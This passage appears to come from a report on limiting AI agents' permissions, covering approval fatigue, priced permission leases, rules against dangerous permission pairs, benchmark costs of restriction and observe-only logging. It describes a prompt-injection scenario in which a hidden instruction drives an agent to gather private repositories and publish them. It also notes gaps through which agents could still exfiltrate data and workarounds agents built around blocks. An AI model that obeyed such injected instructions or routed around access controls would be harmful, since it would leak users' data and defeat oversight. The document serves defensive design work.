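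Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 47.7% of practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% approved them by default. A company should therefore save human approval for a few serious actions, and show the reviewer where the data came from.

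### Putting a price on extra access

Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to grant access automatically without letting an agent collect its whole role. Their "elastic least privilege" gives the agent a small baseline and a budget for anything beyond it. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and the agent pays for every minute it holds one:

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum runs over the extra permissions. The weight w reflects how powerful each permission is, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination, here untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third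 regardless of the budget.

In one example, an agent has already read public comments, which are untrusted input, and must repair some public code. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing it uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository also sends data out. An agent that reads first and requests write access only after finding the fault uses 93 units, while one that takes both permissions for 20 minutes from the start uses 240.

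In a second scenario, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute, and each request uses more of its permission budget than the last, until too little is left for a ninth. The owner then receives a single request covering 22 repositories, which looks very odd for a task meant to summarise some comments. The agent never gets permission to publish, because that would complete the forbidden combination.

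These figures come from a simulation with parameters that Parkinson and colleagues picked to illustrate the idea. They have not tested whether the prices change what models do. The budget and the forbidden combinations would hold even if the prices had no effect, provided that every route to the data goes through the system that issues the credentials. But a budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, so it may not prevent a leak, which takes only seconds.

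Forbidding the combination would also hinder ordinary work. In T4, the agent reads a customer's untrusted text and then sensitive invoices. If the company wanted the agent to email the answer itself, the system would block the email. The company would have to approve each reply, or pass a checked draft to a separate session that has read neither the ticket nor the invoices.

### Rules against dangerous combinations

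Noyan's rules for TechCorp also target combinations, but only in pairs, and they exempt departments whose written duties require both permissions:

| Pair | Permission the rule removes | Exempt departments |
|---|---|---|
| Read databases, make web requests | Web requests | Data and Analytics |
| Read databases, send external email | External email | Security, Customer Success, Finance, Data and Analytics |
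| Read uploaded files, make web requests | Web requests | None |

Without the exemptions, the first two rules removed a permission from seven of 100 test tasks after the classifier had already narrowed the access, and the classifier had been right to grant that permission in six of the seven. The rules removed no permissions when the exemptions applied. But the exemptions also turn off a rule where the combination is most common, so an analyst's agent that reads a database can still send its contents to a website.

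Applying these rules in advance to whole role ceilings blocked 6% to 31% of the legitimate tasks in three departments. Noyan proposes checking instead when the agent tries to use the second permission of a pair. This is untested but should avoid most of this blocking, although an agent may well use both permissions when its task needs only one.

Such a check has to track the permissions the agent has used as well as those it currently holds. Suppose the company withdraws permission to read invoices before it grants permission to send email. The agent never holds both permissions at once, but the invoices it read are still in its working memory. Parkinson and colleagues handle this by keeping the "sensitive data" label on a session until the company discards everything the agent has read. The order of use matters too. An agent that fetches a web page and then reads a database hasn't leaked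 anything yet, so a more precise rule would block only web requests made after the database read.

Tracking where data came from is more precise still. The monitor Hossain and colleagues built for their approval prompts records which sources the agent used to make each file. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions instead of informing a reviewer, the share of runs in which one agent caused unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work. These results are encouraging for checks made while an agent works, although the monitor enforced each user's stated limits rather than fixed pairs of permissions.

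### What restriction costs in completed work

In August, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) released Boundary-Bench, described in *Permission Denied*, to measure how much restrictions hold agents back. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three levels of restriction. The first level gave the agent full administrator rights, the second removed those rights, and the third also limited web access to an approved list and made most of the file system read-only.

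Under the strictest policy, every agent completed fewer tasks at a higher cost. Completion rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5). Costs rose by between 16% and 167%, with the largest increase for Grok 4.5.

Part of this loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy prohibited. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, about three-quarters of that drop.

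The agents rarely gave up, and the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, but more runs timed out or ended with a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues examined 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source because the agent couldn't download it. Refusing a permission may therefore use a lot of computing time before anyone learns of the refusal.

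Most of the drop in success was predictable from whether a task's standard solution still worked under the policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, compared with a fall from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution. A company could run a similar check before any agent tries T4 by going through its usual procedure for the task with only permissions b and c.

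These restrictions were the same for every task, so the results don't show how much well-fitted task permissions would reduce performance. The agents also received no explanation beyond ordinary error messages. In the FORGE experiments described earlier, agents that learned why an action was blocked completed more tasks than agents without restrictions.

### Logging before refusing

A company can check what its restrictions would disrupt before it enforces them. In Noyan's "observe-only" mode, the system works out the task's permissions as usual but logs the calls it would have refused instead of blocking them. The classifier left 21% of TechCorp's tasks without a needed permission, and in this mode those errors would lead to log entries instead of failed tasks.

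For T4, the agent would keep its current access while the system compared each call with b and c. The company would record the predicted permissions along with the items Microsoft lists for any agent: the agent's identity, the role and scope in use, the resource, the action, the user it acts for, and an identifier that links all the calls in a task. Someone would then review the calls that fell outside the predicted permissions and decide whether each was necessary.

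The length of the trial depends on how high a failure rate the company can accept. If n tasks of one kind need no call outside the predicted set, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Noyan's limit of 10% therefore requires about 30 tasks without a failure, and a limit of 1% requires about 300. This assumes that later tasks resemble those in the trial, so a job that runs once a month needs a much longer trial or a separate test.

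Logging alone doesn't protect anything, so the existing role ceiling has to stay in force throughout. The company could also enforce the new limits from day one for permissions T4 should never use, such as reading payroll.

A trial like this can mislead in both directions. Some of the logged calls will have been unnecessary, as in any log from an agent with broad access. The log also doesn't show how the agent would react to a real refusal, and Boundary-Bench suggests that reaction could be long and expensive. Once the log looks clean, the company should therefore enforce the limits on a small share of tickets first, and compare the answers, time taken and cost with those for the other tickets.
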